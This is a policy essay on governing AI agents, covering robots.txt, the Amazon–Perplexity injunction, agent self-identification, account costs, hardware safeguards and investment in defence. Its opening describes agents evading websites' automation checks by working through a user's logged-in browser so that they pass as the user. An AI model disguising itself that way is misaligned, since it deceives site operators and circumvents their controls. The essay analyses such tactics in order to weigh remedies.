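Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid, but compliance is voluntary. Many sites also look for signs of automation, such as impossibly fast clicking. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents get around this by working through a user's own browser, where the user is already logged in. The agent then looks much like the user to the website.

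Companies have turned to the courts and their terms of service. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, a website can sue someone who gets around its technical barriers. Amazon won a preliminary injunction against the AI search company Perplexity, and the case points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from both the user and the website. Such a rule would give websites much power over which agents people can use.

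Pattison and colleagues think websites already have too much of that power. A shop might block an agent for finding customers a better price elsewhere. They propose that people should normally be able to delegate to an agent whatever they may do online themselves. In return, the agent would identify itself, its purpose and the person it acts for. The website would have to publish its rules for agents and could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, using the mildest measure that works.

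Identification helps most with honest agents. A website could give them their own limits, contact the owner when something goes wrong and hold the owner responsible. Criminals won't volunteer their names, so identification stops them only if the website refuses or limits agents that don't provide it. Strict enforcement would affect people too, because a website that can't tell an undeclared agent from a human would have to ask humans for proof of identity. That would threaten anonymous browsing and researchers' collection of public web pages. Small agent developers could lose out if websites accepted only agents from a few big companies.

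Websites can often protect themselves without knowing who their users are. They can limit the number of transfers, hold large payments for a day or charge for new accounts. The simulated Brexit campaign described earlier needed 13,000 accounts and about $5 worth of generated text. If each account cost $1 more to obtain, the campaign would cost $13,000 more, however cheap inference became. But a charge would also keep out some people with little money, so delays and limits are often fairer.

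These checks do nothing when an agent can do harmful work without using a cooperating service. For example, an agent can search downloaded software for flaws without visiting anyone's website. The owner of a vulnerable system then has to fix the flaw before an attacker exploits it.

### Whether to extend control or invest in defence

Ansari and Gomes agree that training thresholds miss too much but disagree about where to add controls. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari proposes keeping the thresholds to identify powerful models and adding controls where companies run them. Most of the technology for these controls exists, and they could stop misuse that no rule about training would catch.

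Gomes objects that tight restrictions can push people toward AI use that nobody monitors. People who lose access to a model might turn to a foreign provider or run a modified copy themselves. The restrictions would also weigh heavily on poorer countries. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs, so a downloaded model may be the only one that a local university or company can run on its own terms.

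The evidence for this displacement is suggestive at best. Chip smuggling shows that people evade chip controls, but it doesn't show how many would evade limits on open-weight models. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Those were public tools that employers had banned, which is different from a government restricting a model's release. Even if some people move elsewhere, a restriction can still reduce total misuse.

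Gomes would allow wide distribution of models but put safeguards in the hardware, overseen by an international body similar in role to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chips would prove what software they were running and could limit the computation available to unverified programs. This is the only proposal that could eventually reach a home computer directly. It would also put a monitoring device inside private property, and Gomes accepts that old hardware and civil liberties are unsolved problems. The plan is also weaker for small models, because a limit on computation can't distinguish a harmful agent from a video game or a scientific calculation.

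Advocates of defence expect dangerous abilities to spread whatever governments do. Pilz and colleagues argue that these abilities reach large investors first, which gives everyone else some time to prepare. Open-weight models are only months behind on cybersecurity, so that time is short and defenders would have to deliver software fixes faster, as Ament and colleagues recommend. Better defences also protect against human attackers and closed models, and they don't require anyone to read private conversations.

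Defence also takes work and money, often from people who gain nothing from cheap agents. Software maintainers already can't keep up with the flaws that Anthropic reports, and more scanning would add to the backlog unless someone also paid for repairs. Small firms may lack the staff to install updates quickly, and Ansari's hosted controls would at least protect them from some attackers in the meantime.

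The AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for lighter regulation of developers, starting with compulsory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Published safety plans give researchers more to examine and cost small firms little, since the state laws place most duties on large developers. However, transparency does not restrain an anonymous deployer.

For most of the agents in these studies, defence and checks by the services they access are the better investment, along with provider monitoring for hosted models. Those controls can start now and don't depend on inference staying expensive. The argument for restricting release is strongest when a model could enable harm that defenders can't prevent or repair in time. For example, if a model could help someone design a pathogen, faster software updates wouldn't help. Delaying release by a few months could then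 be worth the setback to research, if governments used the time to tighten controls on the laboratory materials an attacker would still need.
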